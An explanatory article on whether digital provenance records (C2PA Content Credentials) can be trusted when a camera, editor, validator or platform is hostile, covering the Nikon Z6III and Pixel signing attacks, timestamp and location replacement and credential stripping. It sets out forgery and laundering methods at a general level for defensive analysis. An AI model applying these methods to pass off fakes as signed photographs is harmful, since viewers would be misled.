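# Can provenance records be trusted when an attacker controls part of the pipeline?

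## What a provenance chain proves, and what an attacker inside it can do

Provenance is the history of who made a thing, who changed it and whose hands it passed through. Digital provenance schemes record this history for photographs, texts, software packages, AI models and the actions of AI agents, using signed metadata, hidden watermarks, public logs and reports from hardware. Governments have begun to rely on these schemes. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists laws in California, the European Union, China and South Korea that require AI providers to mark or label what their systems generate.

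Provenance records usually form a chain. *The Case of the Fake Picasso*, a 2009 paper by Hasan, Sion and Winslett on tamper-evident document histories, defines a provenance chain as a time-ordered sequence of records about one document, which travels with the document from machine to machine. Each step in the chain, such as a camera, an editing program, a build server or a platform, is a hop. A hop is hostile when its owner, or an intruder who has taken it over, wants the record to mislead.

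An attacker can be someone authorised to add to the provenance chain. Hasan and his co-authors describe an anonymised malpractice case in which a doctor they call Mallory misread a patient's tests and passed the wrong results to Dr B, whose report guided Dr C's treatment. Mallory had a motive to rewrite his entry afterwards. If he had been innocent, B and C would have had a motive to frame him. All three were authorised to write in the file, so the paper's design assumes that each user fully controls the hardware and software of her own machine.

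### The tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, or build a file to match a hash chosen in advance. The hash can therefore stand in for the file, and if even one pixel changes, the hash no longer matches.

A digital signature is a code for a file that only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone can check with the matching public key. In most schemes, the signer signs the file's hash. A valid signature is evidence of who signed the data and lets the reader detect any later change, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard for signatures.

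A public key is only a number, so the reader also has to know whose it is. A trusted third party, the certification authority, signs a certificate that ties the key to a named owner. Without that tie, NIST points out, anyone with a key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. If the private key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate by announcing that it should no longer be trusted.

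A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, such as slight changes to an image's pixels, that a detector reads. It can survive the loss of all the surrounding metadata. A fingerprint is computed from the content without adding anything to the file, and someone compares it with a database of known items.

A log is a list of events in order. If every entry contains the hash of the entry before it, a later change to one entry breaks the links that follow. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for audit trails of AI-assisted work, notes that whoever controls the storage can still alter an entry and recompute the whole chain, unless a copy of the newest hash is kept where they can't change it. Public transparency logs exist to keep such a copy.

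An attestation is a signed statement by a device or service about what it is running or what it built. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet's main standards body, the IETF, a device produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a relying party acts on the result. For example, a bank acting as the relying party might refuse to deal with a machine in an unknown state. The evidence may come from a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner.

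### Five things a reader may want from a record

Someone checking a record may want to know that it is unaltered, that a known key signed it, that its statements are true, that nothing has been left out, and that it is current. People tend to use the word "verified" without distinguishing between these. A signature backed by a certificate proves only the first two.

A signature is calculated only from a secret key and a string of bits, so it doesn't depend on the scene in front of the lens. Whoever holds the key can sign "taken in Lisbon" or "taken in Oslo" for the same photo, and either signature will check out.

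The designers of these schemes do not dispute this. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard for Content Credentials, the best-known form of signed media metadata. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) writes that checking a credential shows that the information is well formed, has not been tampered with and comes from a signer on a known trust list, but involves no judgement about whether the information is true. For Young and her co-authors, the rest depends on the reader's trust in the signer. Even an uncompromised camera can produce an accurate record that misleads. C2PA's list of threats includes a photograph of a high-definition television screen, which the camera correctly signs as a picture it took.

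The word "authenticity" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which covers questions such as whether the content truthfully represents real events. C2PA's glossary defines "authenticity" as a set of facts that anyone can verify cryptographically as free from tampering. A newspaper reader who sees the word beside a picture will almost certainly think it means the picture truthfully represents real events.

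A signature from a known key also doesn't prove who used the key. A thief with a stolen key produces the same kind of signature as the owner. The owner may not even be a person, because since version 2.0 the C2PA specification has treated signers as devices and programs and left human identity to optional extensions.

Completeness is a separate problem from tampering. Hasan and his co-authors define it as the capture of all relevant actions on a document, and they leave guaranteeing it to future work. They reason that a system that records events at one level of a computer misses whatever happens outside that level, and that a spy who has read a document can always retype it from memory. For media files, C2PA gives the example of someone cropping a picture in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials, which leaves the crop out of the record. When a program that does support them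 later signs the file, the signer "implicitly attests" to the crop too, perhaps without knowing that it happened.

Whether a record is current depends on when it was signed and what has happened since. The key may have leaked after the signing, or the signer may have made up the date. NIST (2009) warned that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance unless the reader can trust its source. NIST (2025) has since withdrawn that guidance because fuller rules on timestamps exist elsewhere, but the warning still holds. The usual remedies rely on third parties. A timestamp authority countersigns to show that the file and its record existed at a given moment, and the certification authority reports whether the certificate was still good. These remedies help only if someone checks them, and Golaszewski and his co-authors found that the C2PA specification does not require checking programs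 to look for revoked certificates. A program can therefore follow the specification and still accept a key whose certificate has been revoked.

### A photograph and a dishonest editor

Suppose a photograph passes from a camera to an editor, then to a news agency, a platform and finally a viewer. Call the file that leaves the camera $F_1$ and the camera's statements about it (time, place, model) $s_1$. The camera hashes the two together and signs the result, which gives the signature $\sigma_1$. The editor crops the picture, which makes a new file $F_2$, writes statements $s_2$ about the crop, and signs all this together with the camera's signature:

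$$\sigma_2 = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{editor}}\big(\mathrm{hash}(F_2, s_2),\ \sigma_1\big)$$

The agency and the platform do the same in turn, so each signature is linked through the earlier ones to the camera's. This is a simplified form of Hasan and colleagues' construction. The viewer checks four signatures with four public keys, then hashes the picture on the screen and compares the result with the hash in the platform's record.

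Suppose a dishonest editor wants the picture to appear to come from a different day. Changing the date in $s_1$ invalidates $\sigma_1$, and only the camera's secret key can make a valid replacement. The editor could re-sign the altered statements with their own key, but the certificate would then name the editor instead of the camera. For the same reason, the editor cannot forge an approval by the agency. Once the agency has signed, the editor cannot revise the entry about the crop without detection, because $\sigma_3$ covers $\sigma_2$, and cannot plausibly deny having written it.

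Colluding with another user does not help an attacker much. In the design by Hasan et al., two colluding users cannot forge an entry in an honest third person's name and insert it between their own entries. They also cannot remove an honest person's entry from between theirs once someone honest has signed after them.

The editor still has two effective attacks. One is to discard the camera's record and start a new chain that begins with the editor's own record. Every signature in the new chain will verify. The 2009 paper excludes total removal of a chain from its threat model, and C2PA states that its design does not protect against it. Later hops can remove part of a chain in a similar way. If the platform is dishonest and the editor cooperates, the two can drop the agency's entry and present a chain that runs from camera to editor to platform. This works because each signature covers earlier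 entries but not later ones, so $\sigma_2$ depends on $\sigma_1$ but not on whether $\sigma_3$ ever existed. Hasan and his co-authors conclude that technical means alone cannot prevent this.

The editor can also lie in $s_2$, for example by writing "cropped" after painting out a person. The editor's signature is still valid, and the honest agency's signature on top of it protects the false statement from alteration just as it would a true one.

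To catch the lie by comparing $F_2$ with $F_1$, the viewer would need a copy of $F_1$. The chain contains only its hash, from which nobody can rebuild the picture. Hasan and his co-authors propose storing each change in reversible form, so that an auditor with the right keys can restore the earlier versions one by one and check each against its hash. Content Credentials usually leave the earlier file out. Instead, the editing program checks the source picture's credential when it imports the picture, and C2PA has the program record the result for later viewers. This is a reasonable substitute if the program can be trusted, but an attacker who controls the program can also falsify the recorded result.

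### Removal, forgery and laundering

Removal means destroying or detaching a true mark or record, as when an editor discards the camera's record. Forgery means putting a mark or record on something it does not belong to, as when a thief uses a stolen camera key to sign a picture the camera never took. Laundering means passing an item through a genuine signer so that it gains a valid record with a false or incomplete history. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "provenance laundering" for one case of this, in which an AI-generated image goes through a legitimate signing process and nobody discloses that a machine made it.

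Key theft and laundering require different clean-up. An attacker who steals one key can sign anything as its owner but cannot pose as any other signer, and the fraud ends once verifiers learn that the key has been revoked. With laundering, there is no stolen key to revoke. The signer is genuine and may have been deceived, and revoking its certificate can also invalidate the records of every honest customer who shared the same key.

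Removing a provenance record raises suspicion only where people expect one. They do in the trades that Hasan and colleagues use as examples. A cow without papers is highly suspect, and a pharmacy will refuse drugs that arrive without proof of which middlemen handled them, so a cheat in those trades has to forge or launder records instead of removing them. People have less reason to expect records for photographs on the internet, because Content Credentials are optional, and screenshots and most uploads strip them. A manifest (the signed block of statements that makes up a credential) is therefore evidence when present and "silent when absent", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. Nemecek and colleagues call the result of removal "an observable absence", though the viewer of a bare photograph can't tell whether someone removed a record or there never was one.

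If people expected media to carry credentials, removing them would be more conspicuous, but genuine media without them could also lose trust. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that it does not want a two-tier system in which such media count as less trustworthy everywhere. Young and colleagues expect viewers to grow more sceptical of files without credentials as credentials spread, and worry about the effect on genuine footage of atrocities from witnesses who had no signing camera. The other approach is to store a copy of the record elsewhere and use a watermark or fingerprint to find it again. This helps as long as the attacker has not damaged the watermark or altered the picture enough to prevent a match.

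Any chain with a hostile hop therefore raises the same four questions: which hop is hostile, what the record still proves, what it no longer proves, and what outside the attacker's control could reveal the deception. With the dishonest editor, the camera's record is still valid if it is still attached, and the agency's signature still proves what the editor handed over. The account of the edit is no longer reliable, and the record no longer proves that the chain is complete. The original file on the photographer's memory card, a copy of the camera's record in an archive that the editor cannot write to, or a second photographer who stood in the same street could reveal the deception. If the camera is the hostile hop, the memory card and the archive hold only what the camera put there, so the second photographer is the only one of these checks that still works.

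## Cameras that signed pictures they did not take: Nikon in 2025 and Pixel in 2026

A signing camera is the first link in the chain, so there is no earlier record to compare its output with. In heise online's *Photo news*, a German photography column, the journalist Michael J. Hußmann points out that a picture's creation can be documented securely only while the camera is saving the file. At that moment the camera is in its owner's hands, and the owner may be the attacker. In 2025 and 2026 two people showed that an owner could get valid signatures on false pictures without extracting a key, one from a Nikon camera and the other from Google's Pixel phones.

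### Nikon's Z6III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware 2.00 for its Z6III camera. The update added Content Credentials through a beta programme, the Nikon Authenticity Service. Owners who registered could load a certificate from Nikon's cloud onto the camera, which could then sign its photographs.

Adam Horshack, a photographer with two Z6IIIs, had enabled signing on only one. He found that this camera would sign a picture taken by the other. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, the fault was in the function that combines several exposures into one picture. It accepted an existing file as a source, and the camera signed the result without checking where the file came from. Horshack's demonstration picture read "Hacked by Horshack!", and nothing visible in it had come through the signing camera's lens. It still passed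 the check on the public verification site of the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-backed group that promotes Content Credentials.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, eight days after the release, and suspended the service. Horshack kept going. His first picture had been a photograph of a graphic he had made himself, but within weeks he had the camera sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. In his account, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, he stresses that this was a digital copy of the source image, not a photograph of a screen. An expert looking for the traces that a screen can leave in a photograph would therefore find none. However, the pug came out in two tones, which Horshack blamed on his own rough colour conversion.

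The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates but did not remove the ones already in customers' cameras. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explained that a camera lost its certificate only when it next synchronised with Nikon's cloud. An owner who wanted to keep signing could therefore stay offline. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. It told customers that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". This included honest customers' pictures, because nothing in the signatures distinguished true pictures from false ones. The revocation also had a gap, because common checking programs did not look for revoked certificates by default.

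A signature from the Z6III still proved that a genuine camera had signed the file and that nobody had altered it since, but it no longer proved that the camera had taken the picture. This was laundering as defined earlier, and Horshack said that he had not broken the cryptography. heise online thought the actual damage was probably minor, because few people used Content Credentials and the extent of the problem took weeks to become known. That is a guess, since nobody seems to have searched for false pictures, and a signature check would not have found them.

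PetaPixel suggested that the camera refuse unsigned source files, and Horshack suggested that it never sign combined exposures. Both fixes seem simple, but Nikon would also need a way to stop cameras from signing if their owners never install the update. A year later, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) published the change list for the camera's next firmware in October 2026, and it lists no fix for the signing flaw.

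### Key attestation and Assurance Level 2

Google designed its system with dishonest phone owners in mind. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes the system on the Pixel 10, whose camera app attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG photo it takes. Before the app can sign anything, it needs a certificate from a Google certification authority, which first requires evidence about the phone. Android's hardware-backed key attestation provides that evidence.

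The attestation covers four things:

- The phone is a genuine physical device that started up securely in a certified version of Android.
- Its operating system, start-up software and firmware received their last security patches on a given date.
- The app asking for a certificate is the registered camera app and not an impostor.
- The new signing key was created inside the Titan M2, a separate security chip from which keys are very hard to extract.

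If the phone's evidence passes its checks, Google's authority certifies the matching public key. In the IETF's terms, the phone produces the evidence, and the authority both verifies it and relies on it. Someone who later looks at the photograph relies on the certificate, and therefore on Google having checked the evidence properly.

Each key signs only one picture. If a phone reused a key, an observer could link a picture that someone posted anonymously to one they posted under their real name. Lynch and Hanna say that with single-use keys, neither outsiders nor Google can link a user's pictures to each other.

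C2PA's conformance programme gives security ratings, called assurance levels, to products that sign media. The Pixel 10's camera app received Assurance Level 2, the highest level defined at the time. Lynch and Hanna write that this level requires verifiable evidence that is difficult to forge, and that among mobile apps only those on Android could reach it. According to Young and colleagues, the programme now enforces assurance levels for signing certificates so that a platform can distinguish strongly protected signers from weak ones. A product's level does not show whether a particular phone was under attack when it signed a particular picture. Google acknowledged a related limit in its announcement, writing that the security of any claim is "fundamentally dependent on the integrity of the application ...".

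### Buchanan's false photographs

On 25 August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image whose valid signature identified it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) also linked to a video that YouTube had marked "Captured with a camera", although no camera had recorded it. YouTube says this label means that a recording's sound and visuals have not been edited.

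The attack requires control of the phone's operating system. An owner who gets it in the usual way, by installing a modified version of Android, first has to unlock the start-up software. Key attestation reports the unlocking, and Google refuses to issue a certificate. Someone who exploits a flaw in the running system gains the same control while leaving the start-up software locked, the vendor's own keys in place, and the patch date correct. Key attestation cannot reliably detect this, so Google's servers issue certificates as usual.

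The security chip also works as designed, and the attacker never gets the key out of it. But the chip signs whatever data the phone's software gives it and cannot check whether that data came from the camera sensor. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore make the chip sign any file as the camera app. C2PA bases trust decisions on the identity of the program or device associated with the signing key. In Buchanan's demonstration, the key identified the Pixel Camera app, although the app had not captured the image.

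Buchanan first did this with a hardware attack, physically interfering with the phone in a way he describes as low-cost. By the time he published, software exploits for fully patched Pixels were public, and no special equipment was necessary. He says he tested the software attack on the Pixel 8a and 9a. Google's announcement of the Level 2 rating was about the Pixel 10, so a published test on that phone would strengthen his case, though his argument isn't specific to one model.

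Google can deal with a known software flaw by patching it and then refusing certificates to phones without the patch. Buchanan grants that the design works this way in theory, but says that exploits sometimes appear before patches do, and that governments and phone-forensics companies stockpile exploits nobody else knows about. He thinks these groups in particular should not be able to forge a camera's signature.

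Hardware attacks are harder to deal with because they can work on a fully patched phone. This is why Buchanan concludes that C2PA on Android is broken "in a way that cannot be realistically patched". But software can evidently stop some hardware attacks, even if it leaves the underlying flaw in place. His first hardware attack worked on a cheap Samsung phone until a security update switched on an additional Samsung protection, though it still works on Pixels. On whether makers can mitigate hardware attacks, Buchanan says "in theory yes, in practice not really".

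Buchanan writes that the relevant parties received reports at least 90 days before he published. The only reaction he records is that the label disappeared from his video the day he published, presumably because someone at Google had removed it by hand. He replaced the video with another. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have answered the argument publicly. A week later, Google extended Content Credentials to its messaging app (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). In October, Buchanan added in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026) that a dishonest signer can obtain a valid signature and an honest timestamp that do not cover the picture at all.

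### Why revocation worked better for Nikon

Nikon's fault was a design error in one function of one camera model. The company knew that all certificates issued between two dates were suspect, and it could revoke them together. Once it corrects the function, new certificates can provide the assurance that the old ones were meant to provide.

Google has no such list. A hijacked Pixel receives the same kind of certificate as an uncompromised one, and each certificate covers a single picture, so revoking the certificate behind a known fake affects only that picture. If the privacy design really prevents Google from linking a user's pictures, Google can't use one known fake to find others from the same phone. Revoking every certificate issued to a vulnerable model, if Google's records even allow it, would also take credentials away from every honest owner of that model, and new certificates would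 be open to the same attack until Google fixed the vulnerability.

Buchanan also had more control than Horshack, who could only feed a picture to the camera and let its software write the record. Buchanan could write the record himself, much as a thief with a stolen key could, but he needed to keep control of a working phone.

Both men announced what they had done. Someone who wanted to deceive people would have kept quiet, and that person's pictures would have passed the same checks.

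### Signing inside the sensor

Months before Buchanan's post, Young and colleagues had argued that signatures from conventional offline cameras could not support high-confidence results. They called secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware, essential for capture devices. They also recommended that C2PA ensure a certificate accurately represents a device's security, and that trusted-signer lists be updated after incidents. A top-rated camera app on a platform with public exploits is a good test of both recommendations.

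The Pixel's Titan M2 enclave protects the signing key, but the picture passes through the operating system before it is signed. To stop an attack like Buchanan's, the protection has to cover the pixels from the sensor onwards.

Apple now sells a phone built this way. Apple (2026) announced a feature called Reference Image on 9 September 2026, two weeks after Buchanan's post. The iPhone 18 Pro models that support it went on sale on 18 September. Users have to opt in. The feature was not available in China at launch, and users in the EU could view reference images but not capture them.

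Apple's technical paper (2026) criticises earlier systems for signing an image only at the end of the software processing. By then an attacker may have injected false pixel data between the sensor and the software, or altered the image through a compromised operating system. In Apple's design, the sensor signs the data. Gregory (2026), who works for the human-rights group WITNESS, had a briefing from Apple before the launch and explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its own key on the factory line and never releases the private half. When the user switches to the reference mode, the sensor signs the raw pixel values before they leave its hardware. An attacker who controls the phone's operating system therefore cannot change those values without breaking the signature.

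If the user wants a viewable picture, the phone uploads the signed raw sensor data to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's protected cloud service. The servers check the signature and confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together. They then do the minimum processing needed to produce a picture and sign the result with Apple's key. Apple says that outside experts can examine the software that does this work (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*).

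The design also narrows down when a picture was taken. The phone collects signed timestamps from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and requests another after the picture is taken. Apple guarantees that the capture took place between the timestamps on either side of it.

Apple can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor, while outsiders still can't tell which pictures came from the same phone. That would allow the clean-up that Google's single-use keys make hard. But everyone has to trust Apple, whose signature is the same on every reference image and whose servers do the final signing. Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken comparable protections on other companies' server processors.

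### Photographs of screens

Before Apple's launch, Buchanan expected the company's control of both hardware and software to give it a significant advantage. He thought the easiest attacks might then become optical, such as photographing a screen. Signing inside the sensor does not protect against this. Developers raised the same objection when Apple published its design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

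heise online argues that people exaggerate this problem. Provenance includes who took a picture, where and when, and if an unknown person in a small town publishes a picture of the US president photographed from their own monitor, few will believe it. A picture by a well-known agency photographer standing outside the White House is far more credible. This is persuasive for news agencies, whose photographers want their names attached. It works less well for phones, since Google and Apple both designed their credentials so that a picture does not identify the photographer, and Gregory notes that Apple's verification does not rely on location either. The viewer then has little context against which to judge the picture. A witness in a dangerous place needs that anonymity, but it also helps someone with a fake on a monitor.

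Cameras can check for screens by measuring depth, because a monitor is flat and most real scenes are not. Sony's system for news organisations records depth information with the picture. The check makes deception harder, but it needs suitable hardware and some judgement, since an honest photograph of a poster or a document is also flat. Apple's fraud analysis uses a private AI model to score whether the raw data has the physical characteristics expected of an Apple sensor. A photograph of a screen could pass that test because it is genuine sensor data. Gregory says that other capture apps have checked for photographed screens for some time, and that Apple's paper does not specify whether its analysis does.

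## Content Credentials between camera and viewer

A picture with a valid signature from an uncompromised camera still passes through editing programs, a platform and a checking program before its provenance record reaches a viewer. Any of these can be hostile, but most of the failures researchers have documented at these steps come from careless software or gaps in the C2PA standard. An attacker can exploit those failures without breaking into anything.

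### What a manifest contains

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes how a camera builds a manifest. The camera writes a set of statements, called assertions, which can include details of the camera, a thumbnail of the picture and a hash of the file. It lists the hashes of these assertions in a block called the claim, which it signs. It then embeds the assertions, the claim and the signature in the picture file. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own manifest, which refers to the camera's.

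C2PA calls the hash of the file a hard binding, because it ties the manifest to one exact sequence of bytes. Nemecek and colleagues point out that saving the picture in another format or recompressing it breaks the hard binding, even if the picture looks the same. The standard therefore also allows soft bindings, which use a watermark or a fingerprint to match a picture to its manifest. A soft binding can survive compression, but an attacker may be able to construct a different picture that matches the same manifest.

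The signer can also have a timestamp authority countersign the signature. Call the assertions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the claim signature $\sigma$ and the timestamp $\tau$:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{camera}}\big(\mathrm{hash}(a_1), \dots, \mathrm{hash}(a_n)\big), \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Stamp}_{\text{authority}}\big(\sigma,\ \text{time}\big)$$

The hard binding is one of the assertions, so $\sigma$ also protects the picture. C2PA intends a timestamped manifest to remain verifiable after the signer's certificate expires, since $\tau$ shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

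A validator is a program that checks manifests. It checks the signature and the hash, and uses a trust list to decide whether to accept the signer's certificate.

### The Golaszewski analysis

In April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues published what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is at the US National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They also formally analysed the core protocols by modelling them mathematically and searching the model for ways an attacker could make the signer and the validator disagree.

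According to the team, the specification makes only two security claims. Validators can detect tampering with the credential, and they can detect changes to the file, except in byte ranges that the signer has excluded from the hash. The team adds three goals that it considers essential for any such system:

- The signer and the validator agree on the timestamp.
- Validators that use the same version of the specification and the same trust lists reach the same verdict.
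- Validators detect a change to any byte of the file.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. For the two goals that C2PA claims, the most damaging weakness is that validators don't have to check for revoked certificates. The team's example is the AI image that Horshack had his Nikon sign. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation.

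C2PA made checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional to protect privacy. Validators may only ask the certification authority about one certificate at a time, which shows the authority which certificate someone is looking at. If every picture has its own certificate, as on the Pixel, the request also identifies the picture. The team proposes letting validators download a list of all revoked certificates and search it themselves, which would reveal much less, but the specification currently forbids these lists.

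Checking a credential can expose the user in other ways. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, reviews the full analysis from the viewpoint of journalists in conflict zones. Websites that check uploaded files receive the whole file, its provenance data, the user's internet address and the time of the check. Even some checks that run on the user's machine contact a server every minute, which reveals when an investigator is examining a file and for how long. McCollum also reports that manifests with single-use certificates can contain enough recurring details, such as the versions of editing tools, to link separate pictures to one device. This weakens the privacy argument for Google's design, although Google's promise covered its certificates, not every detail an editor might add later.

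Anyone who handles the file after signing can replace the timestamp $\tau$ without invalidating the signature $\sigma$, because the signer produces $\sigma$ before $\tau$ exists and nothing in $\sigma$ refers to $\tau$. Golaszewski and colleagues did this with a test image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the new date without a warning that it might not be the original. An honest authority stamps only the present time, so a replacement from one can make a record look newer but not older. An attacker could therefore pass off an image of last year's explosion as this morning's. The team proposes putting a timestamped statement inside the signed data, where nobody could replace it unnoticed.

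Excluded byte ranges let users delete private information, such as a location, after the camera has signed the picture. But a later user can also replace that information. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS location in such a range. The team changed the location in a picture from that phone, and a certified validator, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location without detecting the change. Unlike Buchanan's attack on the Pixel, this required no control of the phone. C2PA never claimed to protect excluded bytes, but a viewer who sees a location next to a valid signature has no reason to know that. The team proposes requiring an additional signature for each deletion.

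Some authentic files also fail validation. One image that the Arizona Secretary of State's office signed in a pilot programme validated in January 2025 but not a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so such a credential can fail before that period ends.

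Certification does little to prevent any of this. The conformance programme relies largely on companies' reports about their own products, does not examine source code, and sets no security requirements for validators. The team wants independent audits and advises against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until the problems are fixed.

The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of the team's suggestions, though its summary does not list them. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining concerns. C2PA does not appear to have published a reply. Revocation exists to deal with stolen keys, and the standard leaves it optional, so the problem can't be blamed on the user who lost the key. One could still argue that the verdict of five failed goals is harsh, since three of the goals are the team's own and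 no signature scheme can by itself detect a thief with the right key.

### A valid manifest that omits the AI

The Golaszewski findings concern tampering after a file is signed, while Nemecek and colleagues studied intact files with sound signatures where the editor left something out. The C2PA specification doesn't require a signer to disclose that AI generated a picture. If the signer doesn't, and the AI tool put a watermark in the pixels, the picture has two contradictory records that each pass their own check.

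The researchers generated 500 images with the open model Stable Diffusion XL and embedded Meta's Pixel Seal watermark in each. They gave each image two alternative manifests, one that disclosed the AI model and one that described the image as edited in a photo program and did not mention AI. The Verify site's result depended entirely on the manifest. The site identified the image as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but displayed it as a human's edit when it carried the misleading one.

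The site did warn that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had signed the manifests with a certificate they made themselves. They argue that a certificate from a recognised authority would remove the warning but not the contradiction. This is very likely, because the Verify site doesn't look for watermarks, but they did not demonstrate it with a trusted certificate. They also did not test the systems that platforms use to moderate uploads.

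This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A user can open a watermarked AI image in Photoshop, make a small change and export it with a credential that describes the change. The specification does not require the program to look for an earlier watermark. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that it should, so that the program detects the conflict before signing.

They also built a check for viewers. It reads the manifest and the watermark together, and raises an alarm if a valid manifest fails to disclose AI while the watermark reveals it. Pixel Seal carries 256 bits, and the check counts a watermark as present if at least 75% of them match. If the bits read from an unmarked image behave like coin tosses, about 128 will match, with a standard deviation of

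$$\sqrt{256 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 8.$$

The threshold is 192 matching bits, eight standard deviations above the average expected by chance, so an unmarked image should almost never reach it. In the experiment, unmarked images matched on 50.2% of bits on average and marked ones on 99.9%.

The full test used seven versions of the 500 images, 3,500 in all. Four versions covered the combinations of watermark and manifest. For the other three, the researchers compressed the images, cropped and resized them, or simulated a screenshot, and then added the misleading manifest. In the worst-affected image, about 90% of the watermark bits still matched. The joint check classified all 3,500 images correctly.

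The perfect score reflects how readable Pixel Seal's watermark is more than how good the check is, since comparing the two signals takes only a few simple rules once both are readable. The researchers tested the watermark against ordinary processing but not against deliberate removal. If an attacker removes it, the misleading manifest is the only record left, and the joint check finds nothing wrong. Nemecek and colleagues consider that outcome more dangerous than a contradiction between the two signals. The joint check can't be stronger than the watermark it reads, though how hard image watermarks are to remove or forge is a separate question.

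None of the 3,500 images was a real photograph, so the experiment doesn't show how often the check would wrongly flag an honest photographer, such as one who removed dust from a picture with an AI tool that added a watermark. An attacker who could forge a watermark could also add one to a genuine signed photograph to trigger a conflict deliberately. It seems safer to treat a conflict as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) does, as a concrete reason to investigate rather than a verdict.

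### What platforms keep and what they show

Most people see pictures and videos on social media, where platforms often remove the provenance record when a file is uploaded. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports an October 2025 test in which the newspaper made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it on eight platforms with default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave users any notice, by putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description they had to click to see.

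The companies involved almost certainly knew about the standard, since Google, Meta and Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn) all sit on C2PA's steering committee. In response to the test, C2PA's executive chair, Andrew Jenks, said that users must have access to information about how content was made and that the industry had to keep developing its approach.

Later tests with more files found more labels. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms in its first audit, also in October 2025, and the platforms labelled 169. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. It reported that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the material, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images.

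This is partly because AI companies and platforms use different formats. IPTC, the news-industry body behind a widely used photo metadata standard, compared the results and found that Meta AI marked its images in ordinary, unsigned IPTC metadata, which LinkedIn did not read. OpenAI and Google used C2PA manifests, which Instagram apparently did not read. Pinterest checked for both formats but could interpret only OpenAI's manifests, not Google's, because the two companies used different versions of the specification. IPTC recommends that AI companies mark their output in both formats.

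In the newest test, from 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signs of AI. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Instagram, which did worst in Indicator's audit six months earlier, labelled the most, 14 of 17, and X the fewest, 7 of 17. The two tests used different tools and files, which may explain part of the change in Instagram's result.

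The researchers then downloaded their posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the original provenance data, even from posts they had labelled correctly. The signals that survived were those that Google's and OpenAI's own detection tools read. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own label to the files, in ordinary metadata and as a Content Credential.

If a platform reads a manifest, displays "AI-generated" and deletes the manifest, the viewer has to trust the platform's label. They can't check who signed the original record or read the rest of it, as they could with the credential intact. If they download the file and post it elsewhere, the next platform has no manifest to read. TikTok's practice gives the next platform a manifest, but the new chain begins with TikTok, just as the dishonest editor begins a new chain by discarding the camera's record.

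All of these uploads were also easy cases, since the testers left every marker in place. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts look for deepfakes among posts on politically sensitive subjects such as war and elections. The platform had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes they found. The median deepfake had 160,000 views. Some of these files may never have carried a marker, and users may have removed the markers from others.

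Platforms that strip credentials also protect the attackers who remove them deliberately. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a platform could treat a missing record as suspicious only if other hosts preserved records too.

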